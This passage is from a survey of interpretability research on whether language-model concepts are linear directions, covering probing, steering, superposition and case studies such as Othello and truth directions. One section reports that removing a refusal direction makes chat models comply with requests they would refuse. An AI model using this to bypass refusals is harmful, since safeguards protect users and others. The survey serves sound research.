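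| Word | Original vector | New vector | Score (both versions) | Probability (both versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.64 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.24 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | −2 | 0.09 |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | −3 | 0.03 |

For "roi", the original score is (−1)×0 + (−2)×1 = −2, and the new score is (−1)×1 + (−1)×1 = −2.

The step from "king" to "queen" is (1, 0) in both versions. The step from "king" to "roi" is (0, 1) in the original and (1, 1) in the new version, so the cosine between the gender and language directions rises from 0 to 0.71. If A had added ten times the second entry to the first, the cosine would be 0.995. A suitable A can produce any cosine between −1 and 1 without changing the model's probabilities.

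Neighbours change too. In the original version, "roi" is at a distance of 1 from "king" and 1.41 from "queen". In the new version, these distances are swapped. But the four words still form a parallelogram, because in each version the step from "king" to "queen" is the same as the step from "roi" to "reine".

So the claim that word pairs share a direction doesn't depend on which version of the vectors we have, while claims about angles and nearness do. Park and colleagues point out that training can't single out one version in any obvious way, because the training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities.

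### The causal inner product

Angles and lengths come from an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number. The most familiar one is the dot product uᵀv, but we can also use uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every vector except zero a positive length. The angle between two vectors depends on the choice of M.

Park and colleagues propose choosing M so that causally separable concepts are at right angles, and call the result a causal inner product. Checking this for every pair of concepts would be hopeless, so they make an assumption about the vocabulary instead. If we pick a word at random from the dictionary and learn that it is French, this tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. (The assumption concerns the list of words and not ordinary text, where language and gender may well be correlated.) It leads to a simple choice:

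M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. It measures how much each coordinate of these vectors varies across the vocabulary and how much the coordinates vary together.

In the original version of the four-word model, the covariance matrix has 0.25 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. M then just multiplies everything by 4, and gender and language stay at right angles. In the new version, we get

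Cov(γ) = [0.5, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25] and M = [4, −4; −4, 8]

where a semicolon starts a new row. Multiplying the gender step (1, 0) by M gives (4, −4), and the dot product of that with the language step (1, 1) is 4 − 4 = 0. The two concepts are at right angles again, although their ordinary cosine is 0.71. This isn't luck, since transforming the vectors by A also changes M in a way that exactly compensates.

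M also connects word pairs to steering. Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product turns a concept's word-pair direction into its steering vector:

λ_gender = M γ_gender

In the new version this is (4, −4), or (1, −1) if we ignore its length. Adding twice (1, −1) to the activation for "Long live the" gives (1, −3), and the scores for "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" become 0, 1, −2 and −1. "Queen" now scores higher than "king", and each French word is still 2 points behind its English equivalent. Adding twice the word-pair direction, (1, 0), instead would give scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1. "Queen" would still score higher than "king", but the model would be as likely to continue in French as in English.

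Park and colleagues tested these ideas on Llama-2-7b with 27 concepts, most from BATS. They could use only words that are single tokens, which excluded "princess". Some concepts had few pairs: 63 for plurals, 11 for gender and 4 for possessive pronouns. For each pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked how well the pair lined up with it. They then compared the results with those for 100,000 random pairs of words. The real pairs lined up substantially better for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". That is also one of the relations on which the static embeddings in Gladkova and colleagues' study did worst.

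The other two senses also passed some tests. The direction from French to Spanish word pairs separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the gender direction did not. Adding the gender steering vector to the activation for "Long live the" moved "queen" to the top of the model's predictions and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. For the prompt "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman", with "queen" second. Because Park and colleagues added the vector to the final activation, its effect on every score follows by arithmetic. The steering test can therefore show that they estimated the direction well, but not that any of the model's 32 layers use it.

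The choice of M is also open to doubt. Requiring right angles between separable concepts still leaves one number to choose freely for each dimension, or 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7b. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so. To their surprise, the ordinary dot product also works fairly well in Llama-2, perhaps because of how training starts or some hidden tendency in the training process. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, the ordinary dot product did not capture the concepts' meanings, but the causal inner product still did. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that right angles appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't.

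The method also works only for concepts that have an opposite, and many concepts, such as being an animal, don't have one. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definitions to cover these. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) adds a threshold to each direction, so that an attribute such as "has feathers" applies to everything on one side of a boundary. Attributes are directions in this version, but most concepts are regions. For example, "bird" is the region where "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs" all apply.

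### Making the hypothesis refutable

Lee and colleagues ask what evidence could show the hypothesis to be false. Smith's strong version would fairly clearly be false if a network used a feature without representing it as a direction. Researchers have reported several such features, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

No evidence could refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question wasn't one of the "some". One good example is enough to make it true, so it is a poor basis for further conclusions. Finding a direction for gender in Llama-2 doesn't show that the model also has one for latitude, or that next year's model will have either. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers collect evidence.

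This matters more because Lee and colleagues found that a large share of the papers use the hypothesis to justify a method, such as probing or steering, rather than as a loose summary of past results. They often do so for features and layers where nobody has checked whether the hypothesis holds. If a linear method then works poorly, or only fairly well, the researchers may never learn that a non-linear one would have done better.

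Their remedy is to stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. A claim should name one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset, because changing any of them can change the answer:

- **Layer:** Park and colleagues' theorems cover only the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem.
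- **Feature:** in a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling whether a disc was black or white, but 99% accurate at telling whether it was "mine" or "yours".
- **Dataset:** Gladkova and colleagues' GloVe vectors did well on the Google analogy test but badly on BATS.

Features that share a name in different studies may not be the same feature. For example, Park and colleagues studied gender through word pairs such as "king" and "queen", while researchers at Anthropic studied a gender-bias feature using sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question".

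A claim should also specify whether it is about forming a representation or using it. For formation, Lee and colleagues require that there are weights W and a constant b for which

average over the dataset of loss(W × activation + b, true value) ≤ ε

The loss measures how wrong each prediction is, and ε is the largest average loss that the researchers will accept. One such claim would be that a linear formula can predict the latitudes of all cities with more than 100,000 people from Llama-2-7b's activations after layer 20, at the last token of each city's name, with an average squared error of at most 100 (a typical error of about ten degrees). We could test this claim and might find that it is false.

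To show that the model uses a direction, researchers must also specify a change to the activation and find that the model's output changes accordingly. If moving Oslo's activation along the latitude direction made no difference to what the model wrote about Oslo's climate or neighbours, we would have evidence of formation but not of use. Showing use requires an intervention, which tests the step from activation to output, because a probe tests only the step from text to activation.

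Lee and colleagues also show that one can link Park and colleagues' three senses at any layer without a causal inner product. If v is the feature's direction, adding αv to an activation raises its dot product with v by α‖v‖². This arithmetic holds for any vector in any space, so it shows only that steering changed the measurement. One still has to run the model to find out whether steering changed the output.

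The definition seems a clear improvement, though it leaves a lot to the researchers' judgement. They choose ε, and a generous enough choice makes almost any feature "linearly represented". They also need to take care with the dataset. If the claim covers only a fixed list of 3,000 cities and the probe has more weights than that, overfitting would let almost any feature meet the condition for formation, so the claim has to cover a larger population.

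### Which representations count as the same?

According to Yao and colleagues, a claim can be ambiguous even if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. It should also specify which changes to a representation only describe the same thing differently. For example, the two versions of the four-word model always make the same predictions. If we treat them as the same representation, we can't also say that gender and language are at right angles in it, because they are at right angles in only one version.

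Yao and colleagues express this choice as a group, a set of transformations where we can undo any of them and doing two in a row gives another member of the set. They compare three groups and work out which common measurements still make sense under each.

| Changes that count as redescription | What we can still compare |
|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Lengths, distances, the size of a steering vector, and everything below |
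| The same, plus uniform scaling | Angles and cosines between directions, nearest neighbours, and everything below |
| Any invertible matrix, plus shifts | Whether steps are parallel, how many dimensions a set of points spans |

On this view, the claim that related concepts are neighbours assumes more than the claim that concepts are directions. The step from "king" to "queen" stays parallel to the step from "roi" to "reine" under any of these changes. But we can say that "Oslo" is closer to "Bergen" than to "Osaka" only if we treat the model's angles or relative distances as meaningful.

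The choice of group also affects how we can combine probes and steering vectors. If we transform every activation by A, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe's weights w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. For example, if we double every activation, we must double the steering vector and halve the weights. Researchers often compare probe weights with steering vectors, or add probe weights to activations, because all three are lists of the same length. Yao and colleagues show that comparing the directions of weights and steering vectors makes sense only if we take angles as given, and that adding unaltered weights to activations requires us to take lengths as given too.

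A probe fitted without a penalty makes the same predictions after any invertible change. With ridge regression, which Gurnee and Tegmark used, the predictions can change, because ridge regression penalises large weights and the size of the weights needed depends on the scale of the activations. In the earlier example with seven places, the penalty shrank the first weight by a fifth. If the first entry of every activation were ten times as large, the penalty would shrink that weight by only about a quarter of a percent.

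*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024), for example, studies how chat models turn down requests. Arditi and colleagues subtracted one average activation from another to get a vector. They then added the vector to activations, where its length matters, and separately removed its direction from activations, where its length makes no difference. Yao and colleagues accept that both interventions worked, but argue that the two results concern different mathematical objects, an arrow and a line, and that neither result is enough to support the conclusion about a "single direction".

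In some parts of a model, the architecture limits the choice of group. Attention computes dot products between vectors called queries and keys to determine how much information to take from each earlier position. We can transform the queries by a matrix and the keys by the matching inverse, as we did with λ and γ, which can change the angles between keys but not the model's behaviour. Yet KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to their cosine similarity, so it could discard different tokens in two otherwise equivalent models. RoPE, a common way of encoding word order, restricts which matrices we can use here but does not fix the angles. This particular transformation doesn't change the residual stream, so the cosines between activations there stay the same.

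Yao and colleagues consider the objection that training gives us one particular set of numbers, and the angles among those numbers are a fact about the model we actually have. They agree, and ask only that researchers check whether the angles are stable across several training runs before attributing them to anything more general. They say researchers rarely do this. The objection seems strong when the aim is to monitor or steer a single model, since nobody will ever run the equivalent versions. It is much weaker when the claim is about language models as a whole.

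## Which concepts have been found as directions, and how were they tested?

Researchers have reported directions for dozens of concepts, from the sentiment of a film review to the state of a game board. A direction that separates the examples used to find it proves little, because it may be overfitted to them. Testing the direction on new data gives much stronger evidence, as does changing activations along it to see whether the model's output changes.

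### Finding a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. Researchers collect activations for two contrasting groups of texts, such as true and false statements, average each group, and subtract one average from the other.

They can also train a probe. For a yes-or-no property this is usually a logistic regression, which chooses weights w and a constant c so that

1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

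is close to 1 when h is the activation of a true statement and close to 0 when it is that of a false one.

These methods can disagree even when a concept is a direction, as *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) shows with a hypothetical case. For a numerical version, suppose that truth adds (1, 0) to an activation and falsehood adds (−1, 0), while formal wording adds (2, 2) and informal wording adds (−2, −2).

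| Statement | Activation | Dot product with (2, 0) | Dot product with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, informal | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, formal | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, informal | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This matches exactly how truth is stored here, but using it to detect truth, with a cut-off at zero, gets two of the four statements wrong because formality also affects the first entry. Logistic regression would find the direction (1, −1), which formality doesn't affect, and get all four right.

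For steering, the difference of means is better. Adding (2, 0) to the false formal statement gives (3, 2), which is the true formal one. Adding (1, −1) gives (2, 1), which the probe also classifies as true, but this halves the statement's formality. The best direction for reading a concept is therefore not always the best one for changing it. To classify statements like those in the training data, Marks and Tegmark multiply the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the two groups, which under certain assumptions gives the same direction as logistic regression.

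Both methods require someone to choose a concept and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long list, which it learns during training:

f_i = max(0, e_i·h + c_i)

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The vector e_i determines how strongly item i on the list responds to the activation, and d_i is what that item contributes to the sum. Training reduces the squared error of the sum plus a penalty on the size of the f's, and this penalty pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then read the texts for which a given f is large and guess what it stands for. Lee and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, in which one item responded to words beginning with "w". The method assumes that activations are sums of feature vectors, so getting a list of vectors from it is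 not evidence for that assumption.

### Testing a direction

In a transfer test, researchers fit the direction on one dataset and apply it to another with a different topic or form. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" might detect only that Paris and France are closely associated. If so, it should fail on "The city of Paris is not in France", where the association is just as close but the statement is false. Marks and Tegmark note that some earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not".

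An intervention changes the activation h while the model is running and lets the remaining layers continue from the new value. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the usual changes are:

| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Steering | h + αv |
| Removal | h − (h·v)v |
| Patching along a direction | h + (g·v − h·v)v |

Steering adds a chosen multiple α of v to the activation. Removal sets the activation's dot product with v to zero, so texts no longer differ along that direction. Patching replaces the dot product with that of g, the activation from a contrasting text. The advantage of patching is that the new value comes from a real text, whereas steering with a large α can push activations far outside their normal range.

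If steering works, the later layers respond to the direction. The model may still not depend on that direction when nobody interferes, and removing the direction is a better test of whether it does. For both tests, researchers also need to try random directions, since any large enough change to an activation will disturb the output.

### The Othello board

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, studies a transformer with 8 layers and 512 numbers per activation. It was trained only on sequences of legal moves in Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. Each token names one of 60 squares. The network never receives the rules or a picture of the board, and it learns to predict legal moves rather than good ones.

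Earlier researchers had recovered the board from this network's activations, but only with a non-linear probe. Nanda and colleagues introduced the labels "mine or yours", which take the point of view of the player whose turn it is, and linear probes did far better with these labels than with "black or white". Their "mine or yours" probes were already 91% accurate at the first layer they measured. The best linear probe for black, white or empty squares was not much better than always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game, which is 62% accurate.

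A linear probe cannot read disc colour from a representation that marks discs as "mine" or "yours". A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so the probe's weights would have to reverse after every move, but they are fixed. About half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that identified empty squares and assigned colours at random to the rest would score roughly 75%, which is about what the linear probes achieved.

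Nanda and colleagues then added vectors to the activations in 1,000 test positions to change the network's representation of one disc from "yours" to "mine". They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the edit, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors, because they still fitted the original board. With the edit, the average was 0.10, slightly lower than the 0.12 from an earlier method that adjusted activations step by step using the non-linear probe. Edits that erased a disc left even fewer errors, 0.02 on average.

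The result is among the clearest in this field, although simple rules can also recover part of the board from the list of moves. It doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes predicts correct moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the whole board correctly, and this becomes more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network also uses other mechanisms.

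### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark studied Llama-2 models using simple, uncontroversial statements, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". To find out where in the text to look, they first gave the model a prompt that ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request to label the statement as true or false. They then replaced the model's activations on this prompt, one at a time, with those from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". The answer "TRUE" became more likely when the replaced activation was at the name of the city, the end of the statement, or the end of the whole prompt. They took their activations from the end of the statement, usually at the full stop.

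In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, the directions transferred well. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The probes were not just measuring how likely the text was. For negated translations, truth had a correlation of −0.89 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text, because "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean" is most likely to continue with the correct translation, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets.

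But the direction for truth varies with the model and the layer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true "larger than" statements lay on one side of the false ones, and true "smaller than" statements lay on the opposite side. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true statements of both types lay on the same side. Within the 13-billion-parameter model, the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers and small models represent less general properties, such as close association, and that larger models represent something closer to truth.

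For the intervention, they added or subtracted each direction at the end of a statement about a Spanish word and measured D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The score for turning false statements into true ones is

(D for altered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

A score of 0 means the change had no effect. A score of 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it normally has in true ones. The table compares logistic regression with the difference of means.

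| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
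| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference of means was far better at changing the 13-billion-parameter model's answers. We would expect this from the example with formal and informal wording. The advantage was smaller in the larger model, and it mostly disappeared for changing answers from true to false.

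The last row is a problem for the whole approach. A direction taken from likely and unlikely text doesn't work as a general truth detector, but it still moved the smaller model's answers more than half of the way. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability are highly correlated (0.95) for these statements, but they leave the question open. So a direction can steer a model's answers about truth without representing truth. They also acknowledge that their statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed", since uncontroversial true statements are both.

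A truth direction may help a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to occur with other true ones. The truth of the earlier text therefore helped to predict the rest, and the network learned to separate true from false linearly.

### Sentiment

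In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction running from negative to positive sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They used invented reviews of the form "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it" and found the direction with five methods, including difference of means, logistic regression, and distributed alignment search, which trains the direction so that patching along it changes the model's answers.

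In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, all five directions were similar. The lowest cosine between any two was 0.73, and the directions found by difference of means and logistic regression had a cosine of 0.99. None had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. In Pythia-1.4b, however, the directions had unequal effects when Tigges and colleagues patched them in real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The direction from distributed alignment search reversed the model's classification in 53.5% of cases, compared with 17.4% for difference of means and 16.8% for logistic regression. The advantage of distributed alignment search is partly due to its training objective, and Tigges and colleagues warn that the method can overfit or produce unnatural activations.

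They also removed the sentiment direction at every token and every layer of Pythia-2.8b, and tested the model on real reviews that it had classified correctly before. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Removing random directions changed the result by less than 1%. The model therefore seems to rely heavily on this direction, though not entirely.

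Removing the sentiment direction only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 points. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must have been collecting it there from the preceding words. In another test, Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after sentences such as "John loves parties." Patching the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of patching the words before it when there was no extra text, and 1.15 times the effect after 22 extra tokens. Testing the direction only at emotional words could therefore miss much of its influence.

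It's less clear that the sentiment direction represents a single concept. Tigges and colleagues suspect that more specific kinds of sentiment have their own directions, and that the one they found may be what those directions have in common.

### Refusal and the Golden Gate Bridge

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction by subtracting a model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones. The direction passes both the steering test and the removal test, since adding it makes chat models refuse harmless requests and removing it makes them comply with many requests they would otherwise refuse.

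The best-known result from a sparse autoencoder concerns Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. Researchers there found an item on the autoencoder's list that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they increased it, the model's output turned towards the bridge. Lee and colleagues list other items from the same study, including ones for security vulnerabilities in code, sycophancy and deception. The method doesn't need a labelled dataset, so it can find concepts for which nobody would have thought to build one, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But increasing an item is a steering test, which doesn't show how much the model relies on the direction when it writes about San Francisco.

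### Relations as linear maps

A single direction suits concepts with two sides, such as true and false. The relation between musicians and their instruments is different, because it has many possible answers. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one linear formula could convert the activation for any musician into the one from which the model predicts "trumpet" or "guitar":

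o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the activation at the last token of the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer, and o is the final activation just before the answer. W is a matrix, b is a vector, and β is a number that corrects W's tendency to underestimate changes. In GPT-J, the main model in the study, W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 17 million numbers.

Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from the model, without training it, by working out how much a small change to each entry of s would change each entry of o. These rates of change describe the model exactly only for tiny changes to one subject, so they averaged the results for eight subjects. If the model's calculation is close to linear, the average should also work for other subjects.

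They tested this on 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. For 48% of the relations, the formula matched the full model's answer for most subjects. The simpler formula o ≈ s + b, the offset method from word2vec, did less well. A relation can therefore be linear without being a constant offset from one word to another.

Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the formula to change the model's answers. To make the model write that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they computed roughly W⁻¹(o′ − o), where o′ is the final activation for a guitarist, and added the result to the activation for Miles Davis. For almost all relations, such edits produced the intended answer more often than the original formula correctly predicted the model's answer.

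The formulas can also recover facts that the model doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and had it complete the sentence again. Its top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. The linear formula, applied to the last mention of the sentence's subject ("England" in this example), ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

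The method failed for other relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear formula matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

### Common facts and rare ones

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*: some facts are too rare in the training text. They counted how often the subject and object of each fact, such as "France" and "Paris", occurred in the same stretch of training text, and tested whether the backwards edit worked. They used GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, whose training data is public.

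Across relations, the average number of times a subject and its object occurred together had a correlation of 0.82 with the success of the edit. The counts for subjects or objects alone had weaker correlations (0.66 and 0.59). The edit succeeded over 90% of the time when the average joint count was above about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It made no difference when in training the model reached this count. Some relations were already linear after 41 billion of the roughly 2 trillion training tokens.

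Models may have no representation of some rare facts because they never learned them. This may explain part of the pattern, since the count also has a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy. But when given a few examples, OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time, while the edit worked only 44% of the time, for pairs that occurred together just 21 times on average. The model had evidently learned most of these facts and must have retrieved many of them in some way that the linear formula doesn't capture. Since the edit still worked for some of these pairs, rarity doesn't rule out a linear map. The study covers only 25 relations and three models, and it does not vary frequency while keeping everything else the same.

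Even a formula that works may not represent the relation it is named after. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's formula to the subjects of all the other relations. A formula that captured only its own relation should fail on the rest. Many did fail, but several were over 70% accurate on a relation they had not been fitted to. The formulas for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait overlapped, as did those for the country of a capital city and the country of a dish. The formula for a word's first letter was good at superlatives, probably because a word like "hardest" begins with the same token as "hard".

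Christ and colleagues conclude that the formulas extract broad properties, such as "the country that goes with this". They also compressed all 47 formulas, about 788 million numbers, into a shared structure of under a million, which would be surprising if the relations were separate. But the compressed formulas were not very accurate on new subjects. On a larger set of 79 relations, they scored 42%, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer.

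### When steering fails

Most of the steering results above are averages, which can hide many failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites studies in which the same vector had the intended effect on some inputs, no effect on others, and the opposite effect on still others. For some behaviours, steering hardly worked. It also tended to work less well when the prompt differed from those used to find the vector, and strong steering made the text worse.

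To see why, Braun used 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of an AI assistant, and steered the chat version of Llama-2-7b with differences of means. Steering was more reliable when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector, and when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. Suppose instead that the difference is (1, 0) for half of the pairs and (−0.8, 0.6) for the other half. The average is (0.1, 0.3), which is only about a third as long as either difference and has a cosine of 0.32 with both, so it doesn't describe any of the examples well.

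According to Braun, the differences scatter because many behaviours are not stored as a straight direction, so no single vector can approximate them well. This is plausible, but poorly chosen questions could produce the same scatter. If a dataset on "ambition" mixes questions about money, power and self-improvement, the differences will point different ways even if each of these topics has a direction of its own.

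Braun also used seven types of prompt to find vectors for each behaviour. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. So a vector that steers a behaviour reliably isn't necessarily the only one that does, and which one a researcher finds depends on the prompts.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to current models in ordinary use. The newest language model in Lee and colleagues' table of evidence is Qwen 2.5, from 2024. Most of the tests used single sentences or short prompts, whereas a chat can be many thousands of tokens long. The sentiment experiments suggest that distance matters, since a couple of dozen irrelevant tokens changed where in the text the model relied most on the direction.

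## How do many concepts share one space, and do related ones lie close together?

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another. Language models appear to use far more features than that. The sparse autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, produced millions for Claude 3 Sonnet. If each feature has its own direction, many of the directions must be at least slightly off a right angle to one another. Researchers call this superposition. Superposition complicates the claim that related concepts are neighbours, since two directions may be close together only for lack of room.

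### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, Wᵀh measures h along each of these directions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, and errors on important features count for more. Real features seem to be sparse too; for example, Elhage and colleagues point out that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King.

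In one experiment, a network had only two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

The opposite pairs are easier to understand in a smaller case, where two features share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. If the first feature has the value 0.8 and the second is absent, h is 0.8, the two readings are 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns the second into 0, which is correct. If the first is 0.8 and the second is 0.5, h is 0.3, and the network recovers 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. Sharing a dimension therefore causes no error unless both features are present, which is rare in sparse data. With five features, two or more are present in 26% of inputs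 at 80% sparsity but in only 8% at 90%.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions have a cosine of −0.81. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are absent, the five readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, but the two of 0.31 remain. The network reduces them with a slightly negative bias b and makes its vectors a little longer to compensate.

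These unwanted readings are called interference. Without the ReLU, the error that training tries to reduce is roughly

Σ I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ I_j (W_j·W_i)²

where I is the importance of a feature and the second sum covers every pair of different features. The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions leave right angles. In this linear version, it is never worth storing more features than there are dimensions. ReLU changes the balance because it makes negative interference harmless whenever only one feature is present. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) accordingly describes interference as harmful when the dot product between two directions is positive.

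With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the networks used half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity, again arranging features in opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues also found triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes, but they think there is a good chance that these shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model. This is hard to check because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which repeats the set-up with 100 features in 20 dimensions, notes that one can measure superposition exactly only if one knows those features.

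### Features that occur together

In the experiments above, each feature appeared independently of the others, but real features tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an image classifier, where fur, ears and eyes often appear together, as do windows, doors and corners. They imitated this with sets of features that were always present together, and with other sets in which only one feature could be present at a time.

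| Features | Room available | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Always present together | 4 features (2 pairs) in 2 dimensions | Partners at right angles |
| Always present together | 6 features (3 pairs) in 2 dimensions | Partners side by side |
| Always present together, less sparse | 6 features (3 pairs) in 2 dimensions | Partners merged into one direction |
| Never present together | 4 features (2 pairs) in 2 dimensions | Partners in opposite directions |

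If two features always appear together, any interference between them causes errors every time, so right angles are best. When there isn't enough room for that, opposite directions are the worst choice because the two values largely cancel, as 0.8 and 0.5 did above. If their directions are close together, each feature raises the reading of the other, but only when the other is present anyway. When features merge, the network keeps only something like their sum. For example, it might represent "furry, with ears" but not how much of each there was.

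A larger experiment had two sets of ten features in a space of ten dimensions. Within each set, the directions were almost exactly at right angles, so the overlap was between the sets. If the image classifier followed the same pattern, the direction for "fur" would overlap with those for "windows" and "doors" instead of the one for "ears".

So whether superposition makes related concepts neighbours depends on how much space there is. Features that occur together end up side by side only when space is tight, and with a bit more room the nearest direction may belong to something unrelated. The toy networks also only had to recover their input, whereas a language model has to predict text, which may be easier if it treats "Oslo" and "Bergen" alike.

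### How many features fit?

Garg and colleagues consider m features, of which at most k are present at once, with values between −1 and 1. They ask how many dimensions a layer needs if its activations are sums of feature vectors and every feature's value must be recoverable to within ε. The answer depends on whether the recovery has to be linear.

| Method of recovery | Dimensions needed, up to a constant factor |
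|---|---|
| Any method | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear probes | k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |

In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, because m appears only inside a logarithm. However, linear recovery requires the number of dimensions to grow with roughly the square of k, instead of with k itself.

The square comes from adding up interference. If the probe for feature i is the feature's own vector a_i, scaled to length 1, its reading is

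z_i + Σ z_j (a_i·a_j)

where z_i is the true value and the sum covers the other features that are present. If no two vectors have a cosine above μ in size, the sum is at most kμ, so we need μ = ε/k. For vectors chosen at random, Garg and colleagues show that this holds for every pair, except with probability δ, if the number of dimensions is

d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m − ln δ)

Since 1/μ² is k²/ε², doubling k requires four times as many dimensions.

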